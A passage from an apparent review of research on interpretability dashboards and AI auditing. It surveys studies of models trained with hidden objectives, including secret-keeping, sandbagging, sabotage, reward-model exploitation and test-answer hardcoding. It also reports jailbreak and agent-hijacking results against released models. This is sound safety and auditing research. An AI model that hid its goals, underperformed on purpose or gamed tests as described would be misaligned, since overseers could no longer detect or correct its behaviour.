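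The empathy reading might also depend partly on the topic. The paper describes two participants who talked with the chatbot about personal finance, and the reading turned negative for both. One of them, P146, agreed with it and found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring". But a dry answer about retirement accounts doesn't necessarily show a lack of empathy.

The researchers used activations because a model might be flattering someone without its text showing it. If so, the replies P224 received could have read as warm even though the model's activations showed little empathy, and the display would have been right. Checking this would require a third measurement that depends on neither the participant nor the gauge. For empathy, independent readers could rate the replies without seeing the chart, though that would only test whether the gauge matches the text. Sycophancy allows a better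 test, because researchers can count how often the model drops a correct answer when the user disagrees, then check whether the gauge read higher in those cases.

### Letting people run the experiments

Participants in both MIT studies could only read what the chart displayed. By contrast, *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) let people with no technical background run experiments on a language model's activations. Its website shows a grid of logit lens readings, one for each layer and each token of a prompt, and users can patch the model by dragging a cell from one prompt to another.

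Before building the tool, the researchers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students, none of whom had done machine learning research. The students used the logit lens through a programming notebook and then explored a question of their own. Ten finished, and nine of those found signs of something potentially interesting. One student, looking for gender stereotypes, gave the model a list of pairs that ended "actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

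That student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". Others also struggled to get from one striking example to a general claim. A journalist could easily turn the "steward" result into a story about a sexist model, even though it comes from a single prompt and the model actually wrote something else.

Several students declined to give an opinion of interpretability techniques when asked, or said they trusted the logit lens because they had talked to the workshop's organisers. The students who had been most confident that they could explain how language models produce text became less confident. The researchers regard this as a healthy correction, because the same students were making competent observations.

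The main study compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how language models are built, using 61 participants with no formal background in AI. The 32 who used PatchLens then answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about language models correctly, against 8.66 for the 29 who used the guide. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 questions in favour of the guide to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens, so the comparison is inconclusive, though a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

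PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than users of the guide did, although they got fewer test answers right. When the researchers put the self-ratings and test scores on the same scale, PatchLens users rated themselves above their scores on six of the nine topics, and users of the guide did so on one. These comparisons are rough because most topics had only one question, but they are a mild warning that people can overestimate how much they learn from handling a model's internals.

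The clearest difference was that 21 of 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 people who used the guide. Some of the gap arises because PatchLens displays nothing until someone runs a prompt, whereas the guide opens with a ready-made example. But the PatchLens tutorial supplied 18 prompts, so nobody had to write their own.

Most of the new prompts followed patterns from the tutorial. For example, after an exercise showing that the model remembers nothing outside the prompt, one participant changed the favourite colour in the exercise's prompt to a favourite pet. This suggests that if a dashboard offered a template for comparing true and false answers about refunds, people without technical training could probably fill it with cases from their own field. An auditor who knows housing law would write better cases on that subject than an interpretability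 researcher.

Interpreting the results is harder to put into a template. Lincroft and colleagues observe that a researcher learns something when a patch leaves the answer unchanged, but a beginner can't tell whether a badly chosen prompt or a broken tool caused that result. One participant spent a long time on patching and concluded, "I don't think I got it to work." Auditors need to recognise a genuine negative result, since "we looked for this and did not find it" is a large part of what they report.

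### From these participants to professional readers

None of these seven studies recruited professional auditors, regulators or journalists, and none tested a page like Neuronpedia's pages for individual features. Applying the results to a dashboard audit therefore means judging which results depend on who the readers were and which tool they used.

Data scientists are probably the closest match for technical auditors. Professional auditors have some advantages over the study participants, who mostly spent about an hour or less on an unfamiliar task with nothing at stake. Their job includes doubting what they are shown, and a colleague may review their conclusions. But someone can know how to audit without knowing what an activation value means, and most of the data scientists in the 2020 survey couldn't explain the scores on their own profession's charts. Experience seems to reduce gullibility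 more reliably than it improves accuracy.

The law students are the closest comparison to regulators. They knew which facts a bail model must not use, and they looked for them. The misleading explanations left those facts out, which fooled the students because they knew to look for them. A regulator with years of experience in discrimination law might be fooled just as easily. However, a regulator can often demand the model itself or the data behind it, and the students who saw the model's actual rules were rarely fooled.

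Journalists have more in common with the members of the public who over-read simple charts, although they check facts for a living and can call an expert. In the older studies, the risk was that people would approve a bad model, but journalists have an incentive to find faults. If they believe the dashboard too readily, they would trust the model too little and publish an accusation that the evidence can't support. The findings about willingness to deploy a model provide almost no evidence about this risk. The findings about over-reading are more relevant, because people who read too much into an explanation can trust the model either too much or too little.

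Researchers could test professionals fairly easily by giving auditors, regulators and journalists feature pages for which experiments had already established what each feature does. They would swap the labels on some pages, much as Kaur and colleagues rearranged the names on their charts. Participants would mark statements as true, false or "cannot infer", and state how sure they were of each answer. This would show how often professionals notice a wrong label, and how often they accept a claim about a model's behaviour that the page doesn't support. Unlike the 2026 chatbot study, this one would score people against experimental findings rather than the dashboard itself.

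## Whether packaged internal evidence improves an audit

Even if the council's auditor has the right copy of Gemma, a faithful feature and an accurate reading of the page, the dashboard is only worth using if it improves the audit. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some give an auditor a fixed package of internal readings and grade the resulting report. Others hide a behaviour in a model, give auditors different tools, and count how often they find it. In most of these studies the auditor is a language model, which is cheap enough to run hundreds of times and can audit the same model again without retaining the answer.

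### Sixty policies and ten kinds of evidence

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, took the first approach. The auditor was Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. It read passages from AI laws and policies, such as the EU AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms, and reported what each passage required and of whom. It wrote ten reports on each of 60 passages, 600 in all, with the same instructions every time but different supporting evidence.

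The surface evidence consisted of up to five sentences from the text, which a simple program picked for having the most words such as "risk", "provider" and "enforcement". The internal evidence recorded what happened inside another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It included SAE features with their labels, words from the logit lens, the effects of steering, and short English descriptions of what the activations might mean. Yoo derived these descriptions from the SAE labels as a stand-in, since no real activation oracle was available for the test. In other conditions the auditor got the passage alone, one internal tool at a time, or surface and internal evidence together. In one condition it got internal evidence from a different passage without being told.

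Before seeing any reports, human reviewers wrote down what a good report on each passage should contain. They then graded the reports from four of the ten conditions on a scale of 1 to 5. Grounding means the main claims rest on specific text in the passage. Misuse means the report read too much into its evidence or relied on irrelevant internal readings, so lower scores are better.

| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
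|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone were about as correct as those based on surface evidence, but reviewers found them less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases and less useful in 41. Reports based on both kinds of evidence were slightly more useful than those based on surface evidence alone, scoring higher in 17 cases, lower in 3 and the same in 40.

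Combining the two kinds of evidence improved grounding but not usefulness for two articles of the Chinese rules. Article 29 requires inspectors to keep what they learn confidential, and Article 30 lets people file complaints and requires the authorities to handle them. The auditor concentrated on confidentiality when it had only internal evidence, but covered both articles and quoted the text of each when it had both kinds. The combination helped less with a passage of the EU AI Act that lists when a system is "not high risk", which the auditor loosely paraphrased as low risk.

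The gain in usefulness is probably real (p = 0.003), but its cause is unclear. The combined package averaged 23 items and the surface package about three, so the auditor may have benefited from having more material of any kind. Yoo suggests repeating the test with a cap on the number of items. The grades were also fairly rough, since two reviewers grading the same reports gave the same usefulness score only 53% of the time, though they were nearly always within a point of each other.

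A bigger limitation for judging dashboards is that the experiment did not audit Gemma itself. The policy passage was the authority on what the policy required, and Gemma's reaction to it was at best a hint about where to look, so it would have been surprising if internal evidence had helped much. The experiment is more informative about what an auditor does with a set of official-looking readings when it has to cite something.

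### Evidence from the wrong passage

The auditor cited 10.13 pieces of evidence per report when the internal readings belonged to the passage and 9.65 when they did not. It cited 93% of the SAE entries from the right passage and 96% of those from the wrong one, but only about 3% of the steering entries when they were relevant. The obvious explanation is that SAE entries have plain-English labels, such as "transparency" or "accountability", that would suit almost any AI policy.

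Of the 60 reports that used evidence from the wrong passage, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. A reviewer who knew the policy would agree with the conclusions of these reports and might not check the evidence behind them. Each report had a section for cautionary notes, but only 3 of the 39 used it to warn that the evidence was weak. The auditor had instructions to treat the evidence entries as hypotheses and cite them only where they directly supported a finding, and the entries also carried caveats. Written warnings like the one on Neuronpedia's "Detect Deception" page may therefore do little to prevent such misuse, at least with an auditor of this kind.

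The misuse scores are less informative than they look. All 60 reports based on the wrong evidence scored 5, which is nearly unavoidable when every internal reading is irrelevant, and all 60 based on surface evidence scored 1, with no internal readings to misuse. The 3 warnings out of 39 and the drop in correctness from 4.60 to 3.63 are more useful. The drop suggests that the wrong evidence sometimes changed what the auditor concluded as well as what it cited. It would have helped to know how the auditor did with the passage alone, but the reviewers did not grade the reports Yoo generated that way.

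On 20 of the passages, reviewers also graded reports that used a single internal tool. Grounding averaged 3.15 when people had revised the SAE labels and 1.25 when the auditor got the raw automatic labels without the surrounding context. Most labels on a public dashboard are raw automatic ones.

Yoo also tested how much of Gemma's processing mattered to its answers, using pairs of short questions about whether a text imposes a duty or who holds an authority. Yoo copied activations from one version of a question into the other. For duties, this moved Gemma's answer 14–20% of the way toward the other version's answer at two layers, and only at the last token of the prompt. No layer passed the test for authority, and the effect on duties disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt as a task for an analyst. The auditor, however, cited broad labels from all over the passage as if they explained how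 Gemma understood the policy.

These results come from one small auditor model. A stronger model might well notice that evidence about deployment is irrelevant to a passage about complaints, and Yoo did not test whether people would. An audit firm that uses dashboard readings could easily repeat the wrong-passage check by adding readings from an unrelated case and seeing whether anyone on the team objects.

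### Searching for planted behaviours

The second kind of test requires models with hidden behaviours that the researchers already know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. They trained half of the models on example conversations and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaved that way.

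The researchers then trained the models not to confess. They trained half of them only on examples of keeping the secret, and the rest with a method called KTO, which also shows the model examples of confessing and penalises those examples. KTO produced the more secretive models.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 configurations of an investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, running each configuration 16 times on every model. The agent could chat with the model it was investigating and write that model's system prompt, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right.

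Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool succeeded in 58.0%. It had the target model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, using varied openings that a second language model wrote, up to 100 at a time. The next two tools also used a second model to write the inputs. One had the target model write the user's messages (53.2%), and the other forced the target model's reply to begin with chosen words (51.6%). All three tools need only black-box access, but the operator must allow these kinds of input, which an ordinary chat window does not.

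The five internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | Good examples only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Example conversations | Good examples only | Less than 1 point |
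| Invented documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points |
| Example conversations | KTO | Down 3.8 points |

Internal tools made the investigator worse at auditing the most secretive models. They should have helped most there, because the usual reason for looking inside a model is that it may hide something when questioned. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any of the four types, and steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

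The SAE tool was much like a dashboard, with no settings and no text input. The researchers ran 50 generic prompts through the model in advance, read the activations at layer 50 with Goodfire's SAE, and gave the investigator a filtered list of the strongest features with their existing labels. Neuronpedia's pages for Llama 3.3 70B also use a Goodfire SAE at layer 50.

The investigator had one advantage over a visitor to Neuronpedia: it saw activations from the altered model, which had the hidden behaviour. Neuronpedia's public pages describe Meta's original model, so an auditor relying on them would have been looking for the behaviour in a model that did not have it.

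### The case where SAEs helped

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expressed only when discussing specific legislation. On one version of the model, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The tool listed features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator kept asking the model about AI policy until it showed the bias.

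Defenders of SAEs hope people will use features this way. The reading suggested a subject that the investigator would otherwise have missed, though it did not prove anything about the model's opinions. The investigator then followed up through ordinary conversation with the model. An auditor with a chat window and a dashboard could work the same way.

The case is weaker as evidence about SAEs in general. Sheshadri and colleagues had used this model while tuning their tools, including the filter that selects which features to show. Luck is an unlikely explanation here because the features were relevant, but a jump from 1 to 8 out of 16 would happen by luck in roughly 1 or 2 of every 100 comparisons, and they had 56 models in which to find a striking example. Other tools also did better on this model. Activation oracles led to the right answer in 14 runs, and two of the black-box tools did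 so in 15.

None of the internal tools helped with the models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The tool that worked had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another. Fifty generic prompts may not mention where the user works, and a fixed analysis of them would then be unlikely to show how the model responds to that information.

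Another test suggests that some apparent successes of internal tools come from asking better questions. *Pando* (2026) tests how well an agent can predict the decisions of models that follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. When the models explained their decisions truthfully, prompting alone matched or beat every internal method. A fair test should therefore compare an internal tool with equally thorough questioning, which the best black-box tools in AuditBench provide.

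### Why good evidence did not lead to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools separately by checking whether their output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on that test but still did not help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

One tool let the investigator have the model continue raw text, but the investigator had to write the openings itself. In two thirds of runs, it never used the tool. On behaviours that the automated version of this tool reliably exposed, the investigator succeeded only about 15% of the time. It also wasted attempts, for instance by forcing the model to start a reply with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

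In other runs, the tool distracted the investigator from an approach that was working. One tool supplied summaries of 50 conversations from Petri, an automated program that tests models in risky scenarios. Investigators who read them asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these investigators used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering did more harm because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit. On the models that were easiest to audit, the summaries lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11. A confession that an auditor gets by steering a model on Neuronpedia could also be false.

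The last explanation is that evidence is easier to recognise once you know what it is evidence of. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, wrote code that returned the expected test answers and presented it as a real solution. The SAE tool listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the truth. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried an impossible problem.

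This last problem particularly affects dashboards because they show everything that was active, most of which is harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of their internal tools was too long and noisy for the investigator, so they had a language model remove features about grammar and score whether the rest formed a coherent theme. They chose the cut-off score by checking which one best exposed secrets they already knew, but users of a public dashboard have no known secrets to check against.

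Haiku 4.5 was a small model even for its time, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as investigators improve. Every model in their benchmark also had a planted behaviour, and the scoring did not penalise the investigator for the nine wrong guesses that accompanied a right one. A regulator can perhaps tolerate that, since it can follow up ten suspicions in private, but a journalist who published ten accusations and got one right would be in serious trouble.

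### Games with human auditors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the same kind of game with four teams of people, giving them a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in reward models, the automated systems that grade answers during training, to get higher scores. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams did so by inspecting active SAE features, and that SAEs were one of several techniques they could use.

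That shows SAE features can help people who don't already know the answer reach a correct finding, which is more than most studies of SAEs have shown. It does not show that the teams would have succeeded with SAEs alone, as a dashboard user would have to. With only four teams, it would also be hard to separate the value of any one tool from the skill of its users.

An AI agent later had much less success with the same model. The agent, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

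Another game involved sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) did not try SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied Goodfire's ready-made SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to two of the sandbagging models, which were fine-tuned versions of Llama. Some of the most active features looked suspicious, but the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, and the auditors had not been allowed to see the original model for comparison. The team remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

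Few of these games measure false accusations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It tested the methods Anthropic uses on its own models before release. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The test was easy because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and two harmless models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

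### How realistic the planted behaviours are

All these games depend on behaviours that researchers deliberately added, usually through brief fine-tuning on a single theme. Such training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, so the games may make internal tools look better than they are.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this with three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject was military. They planted each habit in small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that every version showed it about equally often. In the most realistic method, they worked the habit into data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. They also trained further models on the answers of models that already had a habit (distillation).

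Internal tools detected a habit much more easily in some versions than in others, even though the models behaved nearly the same. The realistic method usually produced models that were among the hardest to read. Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% in the distilled ones. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

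The best readings in this study generally came from comparing a model with the version it was trained from. This is encouraging for audits where the airline hands over its fine-tuned copy of Gemma, because the auditor can download Google's original and compare the two. A public dashboard shows only one of them, so it doesn't allow that comparison.

Realistic models are not always harder to interpret, though. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour often damages a model's other abilities, and that for some behaviours this damage makes internal readings less informative. The researchers retrained 80 of the models from the Pando benchmark with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most at revealing a model's hidden rule where retraining did most to restore the model's general knowledge and conversational ability.

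The same researchers then planted more serious biases in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that answers medical questions. One group of models was biased towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, another towards treating young patients aggressively, and a third towards giving Asian patients low doses. An auditing agent investigated 163 of these models by chatting with them, and in some runs it could also use SAE features, the Jacobian lens or honesty steering. All three tools helped with the race bias. With the age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

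Chat alone worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79). The value of examining a model's internals therefore depended on which bias the model had and how much its reasoning revealed that bias, and an auditor would not know either at the start.

Models with planted behaviors can also learn unintended ones. Because of a mistake in AuditBench's training data, many of the KTO models learned to end a reply by writing the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues noticed this in about 20% of the conversations they sampled, then corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments. A team that missed such a fault could easily measure how well its tools detect the fault rather than the planted behavior.

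### Behaviours that nobody planted

The closest test to the journalist's situation used Gemma 3 27B as Google released it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for strange, spontaneous behavior in the model. For example, they asked it to explain code in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrongly gave 9 as the top value. The code's two inputs had misleading names, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

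The researchers collected 1,294 claims of this kind about Gemma, each stating that a particular change to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. About half were true. They had strong language models read the conversation and estimate how likely each claim was to be true. In some runs, the predictors could consult an internal tool up to five times. The SAE tool used Google's SAEs with Neuronpedia's labels, and the predictor chose which tokens to look up, much like a person typing a conversation into the Neuronpedia website.

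The scores give the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Also a natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Also an SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

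No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. These predictors were much stronger than the investigator in AuditBench, so misuse by weak agents does not fully explain the trouble with internal tools. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Tests on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, gave the same result.

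The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. It contained vaguer hints about nearly half of the true claims, but also about 30% of the false ones, and a careful reader could have inferred most of those hints from the conversation alone.

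Sometimes the readings were misleading. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt, but the autoencoder's descriptions were about naming famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor had identified the true source and narrowly favoured the right answer without the descriptions, but it switched to the wrong answer when given them.

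Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they activate concepts that don't fit the context. If a model is hiding the word "tree", the concept of a tree is active when nothing in the conversation calls for it. But when a model misreads code because of a variable's name, all the active concepts fit the context. Someone using a dashboard would see features for code, ranges and random numbers, and would have no reason to suspect any of them.

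This is one study, and its predictors could only read activations. The researchers barred steering and patching because changing the activations comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to forecast. A dashboard that allows steering might therefore do better than these scores suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of the field, calls getting clear gains from such tools an open challenge, citing this result.

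An auditor can test for behaviours like these more simply by changing the prompt and counting the results. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1.90 in fees per investigation for an AI agent to do this, not counting the cost of running Gemma. The council's auditor could check whether the housing assistant gives worse answers to people with foreign names by swapping the names and asking again, without looking at any features.

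Features may be less valuable as leads once a behaviour is known. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had helped researchers work out why a model behaved strangely. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the right cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Deciding which guess was right was harder, and the tools had not helped with that. Features may still be useful when nobody has noticed a behaviour yet, as with the model that was sceptical about AI regulation.

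Some questions can't be settled by changing the prompt. For example, a model might behave well because it suspects a test, without saying so, and it may be impossible to remove the cue if nobody knows what it was. Developers already use internal readings for such questions, but they usually hedge their conclusions because they have no known answer to check them against. Karvonen and colleagues regard the tools' failure on easier questions as a bad sign for these harder ones.

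## What outsiders have found in released models and what access it took

Outsiders have published findings about released models, some by examining the models' internals and others by running ordinary tests on a downloaded copy. None of the cases below began with a public dashboard.

### Villain features in Llama and Qwen

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may start fantasising about world domination. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's researchers used SAEs to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and found several features for unpleasant characters. GPT-4o's weights are private, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment on the same model. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona”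 features in open-weight models*, partly reproduced it on two released models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers first trained SAEs with 131,072 features on the original models. They then fine-tuned a copy of each model on bad medical advice and gave both versions the same medical questions. They averaged each version's activations at the last token before the answer and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents what the fine-tuning changed. They kept the 200 features whose directions matched it best, had Claude label them, and for each model picked ten that seemed relevant to misconduct.

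One of the ten features in Llama was most active on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an evil character without safeguards. When the researchers steered Llama towards this feature and offered it one wish, its answer included a nuclear meltdown.

In the more important check, Arditi and Chen removed the ten features from one layer. This significantly reduced misaligned answers while the text stayed coherent, according to a judge model that graded 512 answers in each test. The write-up does not describe a comparison with ten unrelated features. Some misalignment remained, so the ten features were not the whole cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later reported that features that weaken during fine-tuning matter too. Arditi and Chen had looked only at features that grew stronger.

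After a reader asked whether the result depended on a single training run, they repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds. All ten Llama features were among the top 200 each time. For Qwen, five of the ten appeared in all three runs and nine in at least two.

The same features also grew stronger, though usually less so, in a copy fine-tuned on good medical advice. This surprised Arditi and Chen, who suggested, very tentatively, that any fine-tuning may weaken the original model's suppression of bad behaviour. If so, an auditor who compared the airline's retrained Gemma with Google's original might see villain features grow stronger even if the airline had trained it only on polite refund conversations.

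All this required the weights, fine-tuned copies and new SAEs. Neuronpedia began hosting the SAEs in September 2025, four months after Arditi and Chen did the work. Visitors can now repeat the steering, but the pages describe the original models, so they don't show the change that drew attention to these features. Neuronpedia's *qwen2.5-7b-it · 11-resid-post-aa* lists 131,072 features for one layer. Someone searching that many labels for misconduct might try "villain", but probably wouldn't think of "nonsense" or "opposites", which describe two of the ten features in Llama.

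Claude wrote each label after reading eight passages from chats and eight from general text, but the Neuronpedia pages show only the general text. A visitor who can't see the chats that justify a label could reasonably decide that the label is wrong.

The study shows that Llama and Qwen contain patterns for villainous characters and that bad training can strengthen them, but not that either model behaves like a villain as released.

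### Political features in Chinese and American models

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers. This is harder than comparing two versions of one model because the activations may differ in length and in how they store information. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that trains on two models at once and gives each feature a direction in both. The lengths of the two directions, d_A and d_B, indicate which model the feature belongs to:

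R = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A feature that belongs equally to both models has an R of 0.5, and one that belongs only to model A has an R of 1. Ordinary crosscoders tend to learn shared features, because those help to rebuild both models' activations. Even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average R of 0.89. The researchers therefore reserved some features for each model and stopped them from contributing to the other, which forces R to 1 or 0. On artificial data, this method found more of the true differences but usually also produced more false positives.

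They trained their crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. One of the features reserved for Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they turned the feature up and gave a more truthful answer when they turned it down. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced reply into an assertion of American superiority.

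The researchers checked these two features fairly thoroughly. Over 30 prompts, steering had a strong effect in the feature's own model and almost none in the other. They also used a separate method to translate each feature into the other model's activations, and the translated feature did not produce the same behaviour. When they steered Qwen on prompts about other countries, it still brought up the CCP, so the feature was not about propaganda in general. They then trained the crosscoder twice more with different seeds. The CCP feature appeared in all three runs and the American one in two.

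Jiralerspong and Bricken expected to find political features because earlier research had pointed to them. Their comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a small DeepSeek model is better evidence that the method can discover something new. It revealed a feature in gpt-oss that controls copyright refusals, which they had not known to look for. Turning the feature up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts but mostly made them up, so this is not evidence that it had memorised them.

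Most of the features that the crosscoder flagged turned out to be unimportant. Anthropic, where Bricken works, reports that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates, of which only a small fraction may matter. Some looked meaningful, such as Qwen's easily understood feature for Falun Gong, the spiritual movement banned in China, but steering with it had no consistent effect. A journalist who found a page for that feature might well take it as proof of censorship. Another feature had a bland label about OpenAI but made gpt-oss say it was ChatGPT.

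The finding is only that Llama has no matching direction for the CCP's positions, so it may still have learned them. Even a confirmed feature doesn't show whether Alibaba trained Qwen to censor its answers or the censorship came from its training data. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about that, and an auditor would probably need Alibaba's records to find out.

### Government tests on downloaded weights

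The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has examined Chinese models without looking at their internals. In September 2025, it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When tested with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

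CAISI tested for political bias by asking questions and counting how often the answers matched CCP talking points. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1's answers did so 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models. In an expanded version of the test that CAISI ran later, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with 7% of the talking points in English and about 26% in Chinese. Steering experiments like those on Qwen can show that a feature changes a model's answers, but they don't show how often users receive censored answers or that this rate depends on the language.

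CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the centre's method most clearly. Its staff downloaded the Chinese model's weights and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai appeared to serve the same one to its customers, and they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. The setup mattered, since leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai lowered the mathematics scores by 5–10%.

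GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and didn't state a malicious purpose. A feature page about refusals, however well labelled, would not show which requests fail to trigger a refusal. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on the ease of misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. It did not test a copy altered in that way.

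These findings apply to the downloaded weights. CAISI did not query Z.ai's own service and warns that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards.

Having the weights also let the centre choose its own tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026), some of whose tests were not public, found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The centre had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked tests because DeepSeek did badly on them.

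The British and American institutes had less control when they tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to selected tests. Their overall estimate of the model's hacking ability rested on one benchmark with 41 tasks, and was less certain than their estimates for other models. They still learned a good deal, including that in one of ten attempts the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

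CAISI is hardly neutral. The president's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary responded to the DeepSeek report by saying that "American AI dominates". NIST, the standards agency that runs the centre, has since renamed it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists helping to ensure American dominance of international standards as one of the centre's tasks. The interpretability studies also had links to a competitor, since Arditi, Chen and Jiralerspong worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme.

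Released weights make such conflicts of interest less worrying because others can repeat the work. UK AISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found it similar to Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, UK AISI found it closer to the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI is a close partner of CAISI, so a sceptic might prefer a third evaluation, which anyone with enough hardware can run.

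### Safety dashboards and the press

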